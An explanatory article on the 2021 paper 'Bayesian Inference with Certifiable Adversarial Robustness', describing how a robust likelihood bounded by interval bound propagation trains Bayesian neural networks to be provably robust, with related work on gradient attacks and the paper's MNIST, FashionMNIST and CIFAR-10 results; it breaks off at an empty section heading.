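# Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness: the 2021 paper by Matthew Wicker, Luca Laurenti and colleagues

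## What problem did the paper set out to solve?

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. Each prediction combines many weight settings, so a BNN can be used to estimate how uncertain the prediction is, which ordinary networks do badly. But small, deliberate changes to an input can still cause a wrong answer. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, presented at the machine learning conference AISTATS in April 2021, proposed a way to train BNNs so that, for many inputs, one can prove that no small change will alter the answer. Matthew Wicker, Luca Laurenti and Andrea Patane, all then at Oxford, contributed equally. Their co-authors were Marta Kwiatkowska, also of Oxford, and Zhuotong Chen and Zheng Zhang of the University of California, Santa Barbara.

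*Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* is meant for safety-critical uses of Bayesian neural networks (BNNs). In his doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Wicker gives medical diagnosis and self-driving cars as examples, and says that scattered evidence of better robustness is not enough assurance for anyone who wants to deploy a BNN in these settings. A regulator, for example, may want a proof. The paper starts from the same position and responds by changing the likelihood, the part of Bayesian inference that scores how well a network fits the data.

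### Classifiers, posteriors and averages

A neural network classifier takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes one score for each of $C$ classes. These scores, the logits, depend on the network's weights $w$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$\sigma_c(f^w(x)) = \frac{e^{f^w_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f^w_j(x)}}$$

The class with the highest probability is the prediction.

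Ordinary training searches for a single good $w$. Bayesian training starts with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution that expresses which weights are plausible before any data arrive. The likelihood $p(y \mid x, w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the correct label $y$, which for a classifier is the softmax value of that class. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the training data $\mathcal{D}$ have been taken into account:

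$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(w) \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

To classify a new input, one draws $N$ weight settings from the posterior, runs the $N$ resulting networks and averages their softmax outputs. This average is the posterior predictive:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}^N(x) = \frac{\sigma(f^{w_1}(x)) + \sigma(f^{w_2}(x)) + \dots + \sigma(f^{w_N}(x))}{N}$$

If the sampled networks disagree about an image, the average spreads over several classes, and a user can read that spread as doubt.

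Nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic neural network exactly, so practitioners rely on approximate inference. Wicker and colleagues worked with five such methods:

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples by simulating a particle that moves through the space of weights. Run for long enough, it converges to the true posterior, but it is slow for large networks.
- Bayes by Backprop fits a simple distribution, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, by gradient descent on a measure of its distance from the posterior.
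- SWAG runs ordinary stochastic gradient descent and fits a Gaussian to the weights it passes through.
- NoisyAdam fits a Gaussian with natural gradients, which take account of the shape of the distribution, in a form close to the popular Adam optimiser.
- VOGN (Variational Online Gauss-Newton) also uses natural gradients, with a Gauss-Newton estimate of the curvature of the loss.

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues class all the methods except HMC as variational inference. These methods scale better than HMC but are not guaranteed to reach the true posterior.

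### Surviving an attack and having a proof

An adversarial example is an input changed by no more than a set amount $\varepsilon$ so that the model misclassifies it. The paper's experiments measure the change in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single input value. The permitted inputs form a box around the original, called the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can shift every pixel by up to 0.1, each in whichever direction does the most harm.

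Attackers usually find these directions with gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows how to nudge each pixel so that the correct class loses probability. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, and after each one the operation $\Pi$ puts the image back inside the ball if it has strayed out:

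$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left\{x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(f^w(x^t), y)\right)\right\}$$

PGD searches for adversarial examples. Finding one proves that the model is vulnerable at that point, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the model is robust there, because a better attack may still succeed. A proof of robustness has to cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the ball.

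Robust accuracy, written $\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon$, is the share of test points that the model classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example within $\varepsilon$. Attacks give an upper bound on it, and proofs give a lower bound. For example, if a model misclassifies 200 of 1,000 test images after a PGD attack, and a verification procedure proves 500 of the others safe, robust accuracy lies between 50% and 80%. The status of the remaining 300 images is unknown. The 2021 paper set out to raise the lower bound, which is called certified robust accuracy.

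### The argument that averaging is already a defence

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) gave the main theoretical argument that BNNs could be robust without special training. It argued that the averaging in the posterior predictive cancels the gradients that attackers follow. Wicker, Laurenti and Patane co-wrote that paper shortly before they built a method for provable robustness.

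The argument begins with the data manifold, the thin surface that realistic images fill within the space of all possible pixel combinations. A perfectly trained network has zero loss everywhere on that surface, so its loss does not change along it, and any remaining gradient must be perpendicular to it. The training data do not constrain how the network behaves off the surface. For every perfect network with off-surface gradient $v$, there is therefore another that gives the same outputs on all real data but has gradient $-v$. Both fit the data equally well, so under a prior that favours neither, they receive the same posterior weight. Averaged over the posterior, the gradients cancel to zero, even though each sampled network may be easy to fool by itself.

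This argument is incomplete, because the existence of a mirror-image network does not guarantee that the posterior gives equal probability to all networks with gradient $v$ and all those with gradient $-v$. The extended journal version, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2025), describes the 2020 cancellation result as a conjecture and proves it by another route. As its layers grow infinitely wide, a BNN with independent Gaussian priors converges to a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions. The average prediction of this process is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs, and for common architectures the similarities depend only on dot products. If the data lie in a flat subspace, a direction $v$ at right angles to it has zero dot product with every training input, so a tiny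 step along $v$ leaves the average prediction unchanged.

The conditions are demanding, since the network must be infinitely wide, the data must lie in a linear subspace and the prediction must average over the true posterior. This part of the proof works for a training set of any size, but the gradient along the data surface vanishes only if the loss is close to zero everywhere on that surface, which in the original argument requires unlimited data. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the effect to hold approximately when the conditions do, which is plausible but unproven. They also note that the guarantee covers only gradient-based attacks. Even among these, FGSM can still succeed when the gradient is almost zero, because it uses only the gradient's sign.

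In experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Bortolussi and colleagues found that PGD with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ failed against an HMC-trained network on 86.4% of test images. It failed on 50.8% for the same architecture trained with Bayes by Backprop and 33.4% for an ordinary network. The ordering fits the theory, since HMC comes closest to the true posterior. However, the HMC network was also the least accurate on clean images, at 91.4% against 98.4% for the ordinary one.

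### Stronger attacks on BNNs

In 2021 Wicker and colleagues considered this protection unreliable. They wrote that the idealised assumptions cannot be checked in practice, and that earlier studies had shown that attacks easily fool BNNs produced by practical inference methods. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) later provided the most thorough evidence by re-examining the published code behind several claims of BNN robustness and running new tests.

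In the code behind the experiments of Carbone, Bortolussi and their co-authors they found faults that had weakened the attacks. One concerned what the attacker differentiates. Write $p_i$ for the probability that sampled network $i$ gives to the correct class. A BNN answers with the average of the $p_i$, so the appropriate attack follows the first of these two gradients, while the code followed the second:

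$$-\nabla_x \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i\Big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla_x \log p_i$$

The second keeps focusing on networks that the attack has already fooled, at the expense of those that still keep the average prediction correct. The code also applied the softmax twice, and very large logits caused numerical overflow that set many gradients to exactly zero. Where the gradients were zero, PGD had no direction in which to change the image, so the models looked robust. With the faults corrected and 40 PGD steps, accuracy on attacked MNIST images fell from a reported 97.0% to 2.19% for the HMC network and from 93.8% to 0.07% for the variational network.

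In their own tests, Feng and colleagues trained networks with HMC and three inference methods that need less computation. Each attack step used 10 posterior samples and each prediction used 100. The table compares a selection of their results with those of ordinary networks of the same architecture. FashionMNIST consists of small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs.

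| Data and $\varepsilon$ | Network | Accuracy, no attack | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | HMC | 99.26% | 21.44% | 0.57% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Ordinary | 99.34% | 37.18% | 1.10% |
| FashionMNIST, 0.1 | HMC | 92.33% | 32.79% | 6.73% |
| FashionMNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 92.27% | 34.73% | 8.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bayes by Backprop | 94.75% | 37.17% | 5.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 93.46% | 23.95% | 4.74% |

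Guessing at random would score 10%. The MNIST radius here is three times the one Bortolussi and colleagues used, so the 0.57% and the 86.4% are not directly comparable. But Feng and colleagues repeated their tests at smaller radii and again saw no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks. The 86.4% also comes from a 15-step attack that followed the averaged gradient, the weaker of the two forms above. It is best read as an upper bound on robust accuracy, and probably a loose one. However, Bortolussi and colleagues also tried an attack that does not use the network's gradients, and their BNNs resisted it better than ordinary networks did.

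The theorem does not cover finite networks with approximate posteriors, so none of this refutes it. Feng and colleagues say they do not contest it.

An attack that fools a BNN can also lower its uncertainty. Feng and colleagues tested this on an even mix of clean and attacked MNIST images, rejecting the inputs on which the model was most uncertain. They averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. On this measure, perfect detection of attacks would score 87.5% and random rejection 50%. Against a two-stage attack that first changes the label and then lowers the uncertainty, HMC scored about 60%, while the other three methods, which need less computation, scored between 17% and 28%. Their scores fell below 50% because they were more confident about the attacked images than about the clean ones.

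Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) generalised this kind of attack in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*. Their attacker chooses a target, either a particular prediction or an entire predictive distribution, and changes the input within a permitted radius to bring the model's output as close to that target as possible. In the basic version the attacker knows the model fully, but the method needs only samples from the posterior predictive, so it works with any inference method that produces them. The researchers applied it to models ranging from Bayesian linear regression to a BNN, and report that it is especially effective at manipulating uncertainty.

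### Adversarial training before 2021

If averaging does not protect a BNN, the protection has to come from training. For ordinary networks, the established method was adversarial training, which attacks the training images with PGD at each step and then fits the network to the attacked versions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) applied this method to BNNs in *Adv-BNN*. They kept the usual objective of Bayes by Backprop, which rewards fit to the data and penalises distance from the prior, but measured the fit at the worst input near each training point, as estimated by PGD. On CIFAR-10, under PGD with a radius of 0.035, their network kept 45.4% accuracy against 31.1% for ordinary adversarial training, and it was almost as accurate on clean images (79.7% against 80.3%). They also observed that a BNN without adversarial training provided no defence, two years before the theory that predicted otherwise.

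Much of that advantage came from a weak attack. The PGD of Liu and colleagues drew one new set of weights at each step, so every step followed the noisy gradient of a single network. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, averaged the gradient over many draws. He tested only STL-10, another set of photographs. At radius 0.035, Adv-BNN's accuracy fell from 37.6% to 30.3%, level with the 30.6% of an ordinary adversarially trained network that he had tuned himself. At radius 0.07, it fell from 21.1% to 8.6%, below the ordinary network's 10.8%. Training Adv-BNN on the stronger attack recovered a small lead, which Zimmermann thought might be due only to the choice of training settings. Feng and colleagues later classed his averaged gradient as the weaker form for BNNs, so Adv-BNN's accuracy at radius 0.035 may be lower than 30.3% under a stronger attack.

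The episode illustrates Wicker and colleagues' objection to Adv-BNN, that a network trained against one attack may fail against another. They added that the method was tied to Gaussian variational inference and could not be applied directly to HMC or other algorithms. In 2018, Ye and Zhu had proposed a different method, which drew adversarial examples from an assumed distribution around each data point and so did not address the worst case. There were techniques for measuring a BNN's robustness after training, including Wicker and colleagues' own 2020 work on probabilistic safety. To their knowledge, though, there was no general method for training a BNN to be provably robust.

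## How does the method build robustness into Bayesian inference?

What a BNN learns from a given dataset depends on its prior, its architecture and its likelihood. In his thesis, Wicker considers adding robustness through each of these and chooses the likelihood.

A robust prior would favour weights for which small changes in the input have little effect on the network's output. But a network whose output hardly changes anywhere is a poor classifier. For example, if a network gives every image the same label, small changes to an image never alter the label, but most images are mislabelled. The prior would have to favour networks that are stable close to real data and free to change elsewhere, and it is hard to express this preference about functions as a distribution over weights. Choosing a robust architecture is more practical, since one could compare many designs and keep the most robust.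 However, repeating both the inference and the robustness tests for each design takes a lot of computation, and the chosen design might still benefit from more robust training.

The likelihood, by contrast, expresses assumptions about the data. Standard inference assumes that the training set represents the inputs the model will receive, but the success of adversarial attacks suggests that it does not. Modifying the likelihood lets the modeller specify which perturbations the network should tolerate. This doesn't change the inference algorithm, so it works with both HMC and variational methods, and it can be combined with a better prior or architecture later.

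### The robust likelihood

While the standard likelihood scores a network only at the training input $x$ itself, the robust likelihood looks at the whole ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$ and takes the lowest probability that the correct label $y$ receives anywhere inside it. Wicker and colleagues write $f_{\min}^{w,\varepsilon}(x)$ for the logits at that worst input:

$$\sigma_y(f_{\min}^{w,\varepsilon}(x)) = \min_{x' : |x - x'| \le \varepsilon} \sigma_y(f^w(x'))$$

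They then treat the radius as random, with a distribution $p_\varepsilon$ that the user chooses, and average over it:

$$p(y \mid x, w) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim p_\varepsilon}\left[\sigma_y(f_{\min}^{w,\varepsilon}(x))\right]$$

If $p_\varepsilon$ puts all its weight on zero, this is the standard likelihood. The paper's main experiments use only two radii, zero with probability $\lambda$ and a fixed $\eta$ with probability $1-\lambda$:

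$$p(y \mid x, w) = \lambda\, \sigma_y(f^w(x)) + (1-\lambda)\, \sigma_y(f_{\min}^{w,\eta}(x))$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$, the value in those experiments, three quarters of the weight falls on the worst case.

Wicker averages the scores over requirements instead of multiplying them because the product would be zero for a network that is robust at a small radius but fails completely at a large one, the same as for a network that fails at both. The average distinguishes the two. Averaging can also combine different kinds of attack, weighted by how likely the modeller thinks each one is.

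### Bounding the worst case

Finding the exact minimum is an NP-complete problem, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently for every network. Wicker and colleagues replace it with a bound from interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a box of possible inputs through the network layer by layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, had shown that this works for training ordinary networks, at roughly the cost of two forward passes. Each layer with weight matrix $W$ and bias $b$ takes four steps:

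1. Describe the incoming box, with lower ends $l$ and upper ends $u$, by its centre $m = (u+l)/2$ and its radius $r = (u-l)/2$.
2. Send the centre through the layer as if it were an ordinary input, $m' = Wm + b$, and multiply the radius by the absolute values of the weights, $r' = |W|r$.
3. Form the new box, from $m' - r'$ to $m' + r'$.
4. Apply the activation function to both ends. This is valid for functions that never decrease, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

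The absolute values are there because a negative weight turns a high input into a low output but does not narrow the range.

A network with one input and two hidden units shows how the bound works and where it loses precision. Let $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 0.5)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with logits $z_1 = h_1 + h_2$ and $z_2 = 0$. The training input is $x = 0.5$ with label class 1, and the radius is 0.1, so an attacker can choose any input from 0.4 to 0.6.

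| Quantity | Centre | Radius | IBP range | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| $h_1$ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| $h_2$ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| $z_1$ | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

The ranges of the hidden units are exact, but the range of $z_1$ is three times too wide. The value of $z_1$ could reach 0.7 only if both hidden units took their lowest values at once, but $h_1$ is lowest at $x = 0.4$, where $h_2$ is highest. IBP keeps a separate range for each unit and ignores how the units vary together.

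To turn the final box into a bound on the likelihood, Wicker and colleagues use the fact that the softmax of a class rises with its own logit and falls with all the others. They therefore take the lower end of the range for the true class and the upper end for every other class. The resulting logits, $f_{LB}^{w,\varepsilon}(x)$, may not correspond to any real input, but no real input in the ball can give the true class a lower probability. Averaging over $\varepsilon$ preserves the inequality, which gives the paper's Proposition 1:

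$$p(y \mid x, w) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim p_\varepsilon}\left[\sigma_y(f_{LB}^{w,\varepsilon}(x))\right] = p_{\mathrm{IBP}}(y \mid x, w)$$

In the example, class 1 has probability 0.731 at the clean input. Its true worst-case probability is 0.711, and IBP gives a lower bound of 0.668. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the robust likelihood is 0.716, and the IBP lower bound on it is 0.684.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which reverses the inequality, so IBP gives an upper bound on the loss. (The paper calls it a lower bound here, apparently by mistake.) In the example, the loss is 0.380 with IBP and 0.334 with the exact worst case. Lowering the upper bound also limits the true loss, and a low enough value proves robustness. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the clean term contributes at most 0.25 to the likelihood, so if the IBP likelihood is above 0.625, the worst-case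 probability is above 0.5 and no input in the ball can change that network's answer. The example meets this condition because its IBP likelihood is 0.684.

PGD offers no such proof. Every input it finds lies inside the ball, so the probability there is at least as high as the true minimum. Any error therefore overestimates the worst-case likelihood and underestimates the loss. Gowal and colleagues give an example with a handwritten eight and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With 200 steps and 10 random restarts, PGD found no image that the network misclassified, but an exhaustive search found one within the same radius that the network classified as a two.

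Linear bound propagation (LBP) is usually tighter than IBP because it carries linear bounds through the network instead of fixed ranges. In the example, it would keep $h_1$ as $2x - 0.5$ and $h_2$ as $1 - x$, add them to get $x + 0.5$, and recover the exact range from 0.9 to 1.1. Wicker and colleagues suggested that training with LBP might give better bounds but require more computation. Later results on ordinary networks have mostly contradicted this. According to *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), networks trained with IBP usually beat those trained with tighter bounds on both standard and certified accuracy, because tighter bounds produce jagged loss surfaces on which gradient descent performs badly. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that IBP is still the usual choice for training,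 while tighter methods are preferred for verification afterwards.

### Inside the inference algorithms

IBP consists of matrix multiplications and simple functions, so one can differentiate its result with respect to the weights. Inference algorithms that rely on gradients can then use the new likelihood with little change. In the paper's variational algorithm, the approximate posterior is a Gaussian with a mean $\mu$ and a precision $s$ (the inverse of the variance, up to scaling) for each weight. Each update runs as follows:

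1. Draw a batch of training data and one set of weights $w$ from the current Gaussian.
2. Run the network on the clean inputs to get the probabilities $Y_{\text{clean}}$.
3. Run IBP with the same weights, build the worst-case logits and apply the softmax to get $Y_{\text{worst}}$.
4. Compute the loss, $-\log(\lambda Y_{\text{clean}} + (1-\lambda) Y_{\text{worst}})$ for the correct labels, plus a penalty for distance from the prior.
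5. Update $\mu$ with the gradient of this loss and $s$ with its second derivatives.

Only the third step and the mixture in the fourth are new. Changing the update rule in the last step gives robust versions of methods such as Bayes by Backprop and VOGN.

In HMC the change affects the potential energy, the landscape through which the simulated particle moves:

$$U(w) = -\log p(w) - \sum_i \log\left(\lambda Y_{\text{clean},i} + (1-\lambda) Y_{\text{worst},i}\right)$$

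Weights with poor worst-case predictions now have high potential energy, so the particle spends little time near them. The kinetic energy term is unchanged. Wicker and colleagues start the robust version from weights already trained by gradient descent, so that the chain begins closer to its target distribution.

Both algorithms target a posterior based on $p_{\mathrm{IBP}}$, which can differ from one based on the exact robust likelihood. Suppose a second network computes $z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.5)$ with a single hidden unit. It gives the same output as the network in the example for every input from 0.4 to 0.6, but IBP is exact for it, so its likelihood is 0.716 rather than 0.684. Over 100 such training points, this difference would favour the second network by nearly 100 to 1, before accounting for the prior. The method therefore favours networks whose robustness is easy to prove, even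 over equally robust ones. This is useful for a method meant to produce certificates. Gowal and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary networks, where training made IBP's loose bounds much tighter.

### Is the robust likelihood a probability?

A likelihood for classification should come from a distribution over labels, so its values for all the labels should add up to one. The values of the paper's likelihood each lie between zero and one, but they generally do not add up to one. Wicker and colleagues nevertheless stress that it is a marginal probability, since it averages over $\varepsilon$, and "hence is a well defined probability".

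The robust likelihoods can sum to less than one across the labels because the minimum is taken separately for each label, and each has its own worst input. In the example, the probability of class 1 is lowest at $x = 0.4$, and that of class 2 is lowest at $x = 0.6$, where it is 0.250. The robust likelihoods are 0.716 for class 1 and 0.255 for class 2, which sum to 0.971. When $\eta$ has nonzero weight, the sum is one only if the network's probabilities are constant throughout the ball.

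This total depends on the network's weights, so it doesn't cancel when Bayes' theorem rescales the posterior. Dividing by it would make the likelihoods sum to one, but it would also remove the penalty for being sensitive to small changes in the input. In the example, it would raise the likelihood of class 1 to 0.738, above the 0.731 that the network gets at the clean input.

Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, found a similar problem with data augmentation, which trains a network on shifted or flipped copies of each image. They reject the usual averaging of log-probabilities over the copies, because the resulting values need not add up to a constant over the labels. Averaging the probabilities first and then taking the logarithm gives a valid likelihood. By this test, the minimum inside the robust likelihood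 is unsound, although the average over $\varepsilon$ is valid.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, avoid the problem by treating the attacked input as a hidden random variable whose distribution does not depend on the label. Every label is then scored on the same mixture of inputs, so the scores sum to one. However, the likelihood now averages over possible attacks, so a high value no longer rules out a rare successful attack.

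Generalised Bayesian inference offers a way to keep the worst case. It starts from the fact that the ordinary posterior solves an optimisation problem, in which a distribution over weights has to balance fit to the data, measured by the negative log-likelihood, against distance from the prior. One can put another loss $L$ in place of the negative log-likelihood, and the solution, called the Gibbs posterior, has the same form as before:

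$$q(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{e^{-L(w, \mathcal{D})}\, p(w)}{\int e^{-L(w', \mathcal{D})}\, p(w')\, dw'}$$

The method does not require $e^{-L}$ to sum to one over labels. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025) define their robust posterior in the same way in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, the worst attack of $\ell_2$ size $\delta$ increases each prediction error by exactly $\delta$ times the length of the weight vector, so they can write the worst-case loss exactly instead of bounding it. Their "likelihood" also integrates to less than one, for example to 0.32 when the added error equals one standard deviation of the noise. On all seven real datasets they tried, the robust posterior had a lower average loss under attack than the ordinary one, though mostly by a small margin.

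The same argument covers the 2021 method if we treat the negative logarithm of its robust likelihood as a loss. The algorithms need no changes, but the interpretation is weaker because the posterior no longer follows from a model of how the labels arose. Doubling the loss gives a narrower posterior, and without such a model there is no obvious reason to prefer one scale to the other. This matters most for anyone who wants to interpret the spread of the posterior as a degree of belief.

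### The sum inside the logarithm

Ordinary adversarial training also mixes a clean and a worst-case term, but it takes the logarithms first. If $p_c$ is the clean probability of the correct class and $p_a$ its probability under attack, the two losses are:

$$-\lambda \log p_c - (1-\lambda)\log p_a \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log\left(\lambda p_c + (1-\lambda) p_a\right)$$

The first is the ordinary form, which Gowal and colleagues use with IBP, and the second is the robust likelihood. They agree when $\lambda$ is zero or one but can differ widely in between. For example, a network that is accurate but easy to fool at some point might have $p_c = 0.99$ and $p_a = 0.001$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the ordinary loss is 5.18 and the robust-likelihood loss is 1.39. The ordinary loss grows without limit as $p_a$ approaches zero, while the robust-likelihood loss can never exceed $-\log(\lambda p_c)$.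 The gradient for raising the true class's worst-case logit is also about 250 times weaker in the second form here, so training may do little to improve points where $p_a is very low. Wicker and colleagues increase the radius $\eta$ gradually during training, a technique they take from Gowal and colleagues. This should help because the worst case is still close to the clean prediction when $\eta$ is small.

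Wicker attributes the sum inside the logarithm to starting from probability theory. He points out that putting the sum inside rather than outside could lead to rather different posteriors, but leaves open how much this matters in practice. Arce and colleagues also start with the average inside the logarithm, but then move the logarithm inside the average to make the gradients easier to estimate, which gives the ordinary form.

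### Certifying the averaged prediction

Proposition 1 applies to a single network, but a BNN's prediction averages the outputs of $N$ networks. After training, Wicker and colleagues therefore run IBP on each sampled network. For the true class, they compute a lower bound on the softmax in each network and average these bounds. For every other class, they compute an upper bound on the softmax in each network, using the upper bound on that class's logit and the lower bounds on the others, and average these bounds too.

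Theorem 1 states that if the true class's average lower bound is higher than every other class's average upper bound, no input in the ball can change the BNN's prediction. This holds because, at any input in the ball, each network gives the true class at least its lower bound and each other class at most its upper bound. Averaging preserves these bounds, so the true class still has the highest average. The certified robust accuracy is the share of test points that pass this check.

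Suppose a BNN with two classes consists of the network from the example and one other. IBP gives the true class a probability of at least 0.668 in the first network and at least 0.45 in the second, which average 0.559. The other class can have at most 0.332 and 0.55, which average 0.441, so the prediction is certified. The second network could not be certified alone, because IBP cannot rule out that the wrong class wins there with 0.55, but the first network's margin is large enough to make up for this in the average.

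A robust point may fail the check for two reasons. IBP may overestimate the worst case for each network, and the averages combine the networks' worst cases even if these occur at different inputs, whereas a real attacker has to choose a single input for all the networks. If a point passes, it is safe for these $N$ networks however they were obtained, so errors in approximate inference and doubts about the likelihood do not affect the certificate.

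## What did the experiments show about accuracy, certifiability and uncertainty?

The likelihood used in training strongly affects how many test points pass the check in Theorem 1. Wicker and colleagues compared the standard likelihood with two robust likelihoods, one that uses PGD to estimate the worst case and one that uses the IBP bound.

For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Wicker and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, all five inference methods and a test radius of $\varepsilon = 0.1$. CIFAR-10 is harder, and they judged that only SWAG, NoisyAdam and VOGN could reach reasonable accuracy on it. The test radius there was 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The network was small, with two convolutional layers of 32 filters each and a layer of 512 units according to the main text, but convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and a layer of 100 units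 according to the supplement. The main experiments all used $\lambda = 0.25$, and the training radius rose gradually to 10% above the test radius.

For each BNN the researchers measured accuracy on clean images, accuracy under PGD, and two lower bounds on robust accuracy, one from IBP and one from LBP. They included LBP because testing only with IBP would favour the networks trained with it. Most results appear as bar charts with few exact numbers, so the figures below are approximate.

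### Certified accuracy

With the standard likelihood, certified robust accuracy on MNIST was zero for every inference method. Training with PGD raised accuracy under PGD attack to about 80%, more than double SWAG's level with the standard likelihood, but certified accuracy stayed at zero. Training with IBP gave similar accuracy on clean and attacked images and also produced certificates. The best certified accuracy was about 75%, with SWAG. Certified accuracy reached 73% on FashionMNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10, again with SWAG.

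A network with a certified accuracy of zero may be fragile or just hard to analyse. Recent results on ordinary networks suggest that PGD training often produces networks that are robust but hard to analyse. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a convolutional network on attacked MNIST images at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The network kept 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, but a verifier far more powerful than IBP could not prove any of the first ten images safe within 1,000 seconds.

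FashionMNIST was a partial exception to the pattern, because PGD training did raise its certified accuracy measured with LBP. Wicker and colleagues suggest that the less accurate FashionMNIST networks were easier to attack, so PGD found stronger adversarial examples to train on. They did not test this explanation.

They also estimated the largest radius at which they could prove each image safe. In his thesis, Wicker describes a search that started at a radius of 0.1, halved it after each failure, raised it by 25% after each success and stopped after 16 steps. The proofs used linear bounds, which for CIFAR-10 came from *CNN-Cert*, a method for convolutional networks by Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018). IBP training roughly doubled the average radius compared with standard training, and the thesis reports a two- to threefold increase on MNIST. PGD training increased the radius slightly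 on MNIST and FashionMNIST but not on CIFAR-10. The measurement did not use IBP, so the doubling is not simply a result of training and testing with the same tool. However, a network that is easy to verify with IBP is probably easier to verify with linear bounds too, so the larger radius may reflect easier proofs as well as greater robustness.

Among the networks trained with the standard likelihood, those with more faithful inference withstood PGD better. Wicker and colleagues saw this as consistent with the theory that averaging over the true posterior cancels gradients. The evidence is weak because Feng and colleagues later found faults in the attacks behind the original claim. The HMC chain also drew only 25 samples after three burn-in steps, so it may have been far from the true posterior.

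### The price in accuracy and the choice of settings

On MNIST, clean accuracy was similar after IBP training and standard training. On CIFAR-10, Wicker acknowledges in his thesis a slight loss, which he does not consider significant. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 60%. A certificate requires a correct prediction, so even perfect verification could have raised certified accuracy from 50% to only about 60%. Roughly five in six correctly classified images were certified.

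The results depended heavily on $\lambda$, the weight on the clean prediction, which Wicker and colleagues set to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on MNIST. For Bayes by Backprop trained with IBP, certified accuracy rose by about 50 percentage points as $\lambda$ fell from 0.75 to 0.25, and the results for NoisyAdam and VOGN also changed considerably. With PGD training, SWAG was the sensitive method, gaining about 20 percentage points of accuracy under attack for each step down in $\lambda$.

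The upper limit on the robust-likelihood loss may explain this. For a network that is certain of the correct label on the clean image, the limit is $-\log \lambda$, or 0.29 when $\lambda = 0.75$ and 1.39 when $\lambda = 0.25$. So at $\lambda = 0.75$, a complete lack of robustness adds very little to the loss. The study did not include $\lambda = 0$, where only the worst case counts, although Wicker notes that this choice has consistently given the best robustness in ordinary adversarial training.

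The training radius $\eta$ also had to suit the test radius. With IBP, setting $\eta$ below 0.1 lowered the certified accuracy at a test radius of 0.1, and setting it far above 0.1 made learning harder for the variational methods. SWAG and Bayes by Backprop already had trouble at $\eta = 0.15$ when trained with PGD, perhaps because a single layer of 512 units was too small for the task.

Wicker and colleagues also replaced the two fixed radii with continuous distributions, drawing ten radii for each batch of training data. They tried a Rayleigh and an exponential distribution, both with scale $\eta = 0.1$:

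$$p_\varepsilon(\varepsilon) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\eta^2}\, e^{-\varepsilon^2/2\eta^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_\varepsilon(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\eta}\, e^{-\varepsilon/\eta}$$

With PGD training, these two distributions raised robustness to attack by about 4% and 5% on average. With IBP training, both gave worse results than the two fixed radii. Wicker attributes this to fewer strong attacks during training. The formulas partly support this, since a radius of at least 0.1 has probability 0.61 under the Rayleigh distribution and 0.37 under the exponential, compared with 0.75 in the main experiments. But under both distributions about one draw in seven exceeds 0.2, twice the test radius. A large fixed $\eta$ harmed training, so these draws may have too. Wicker recommends a fixed radius equal to the target, or a continuous distribution with a slightly larger scale.

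### Comparison with ordinary networks

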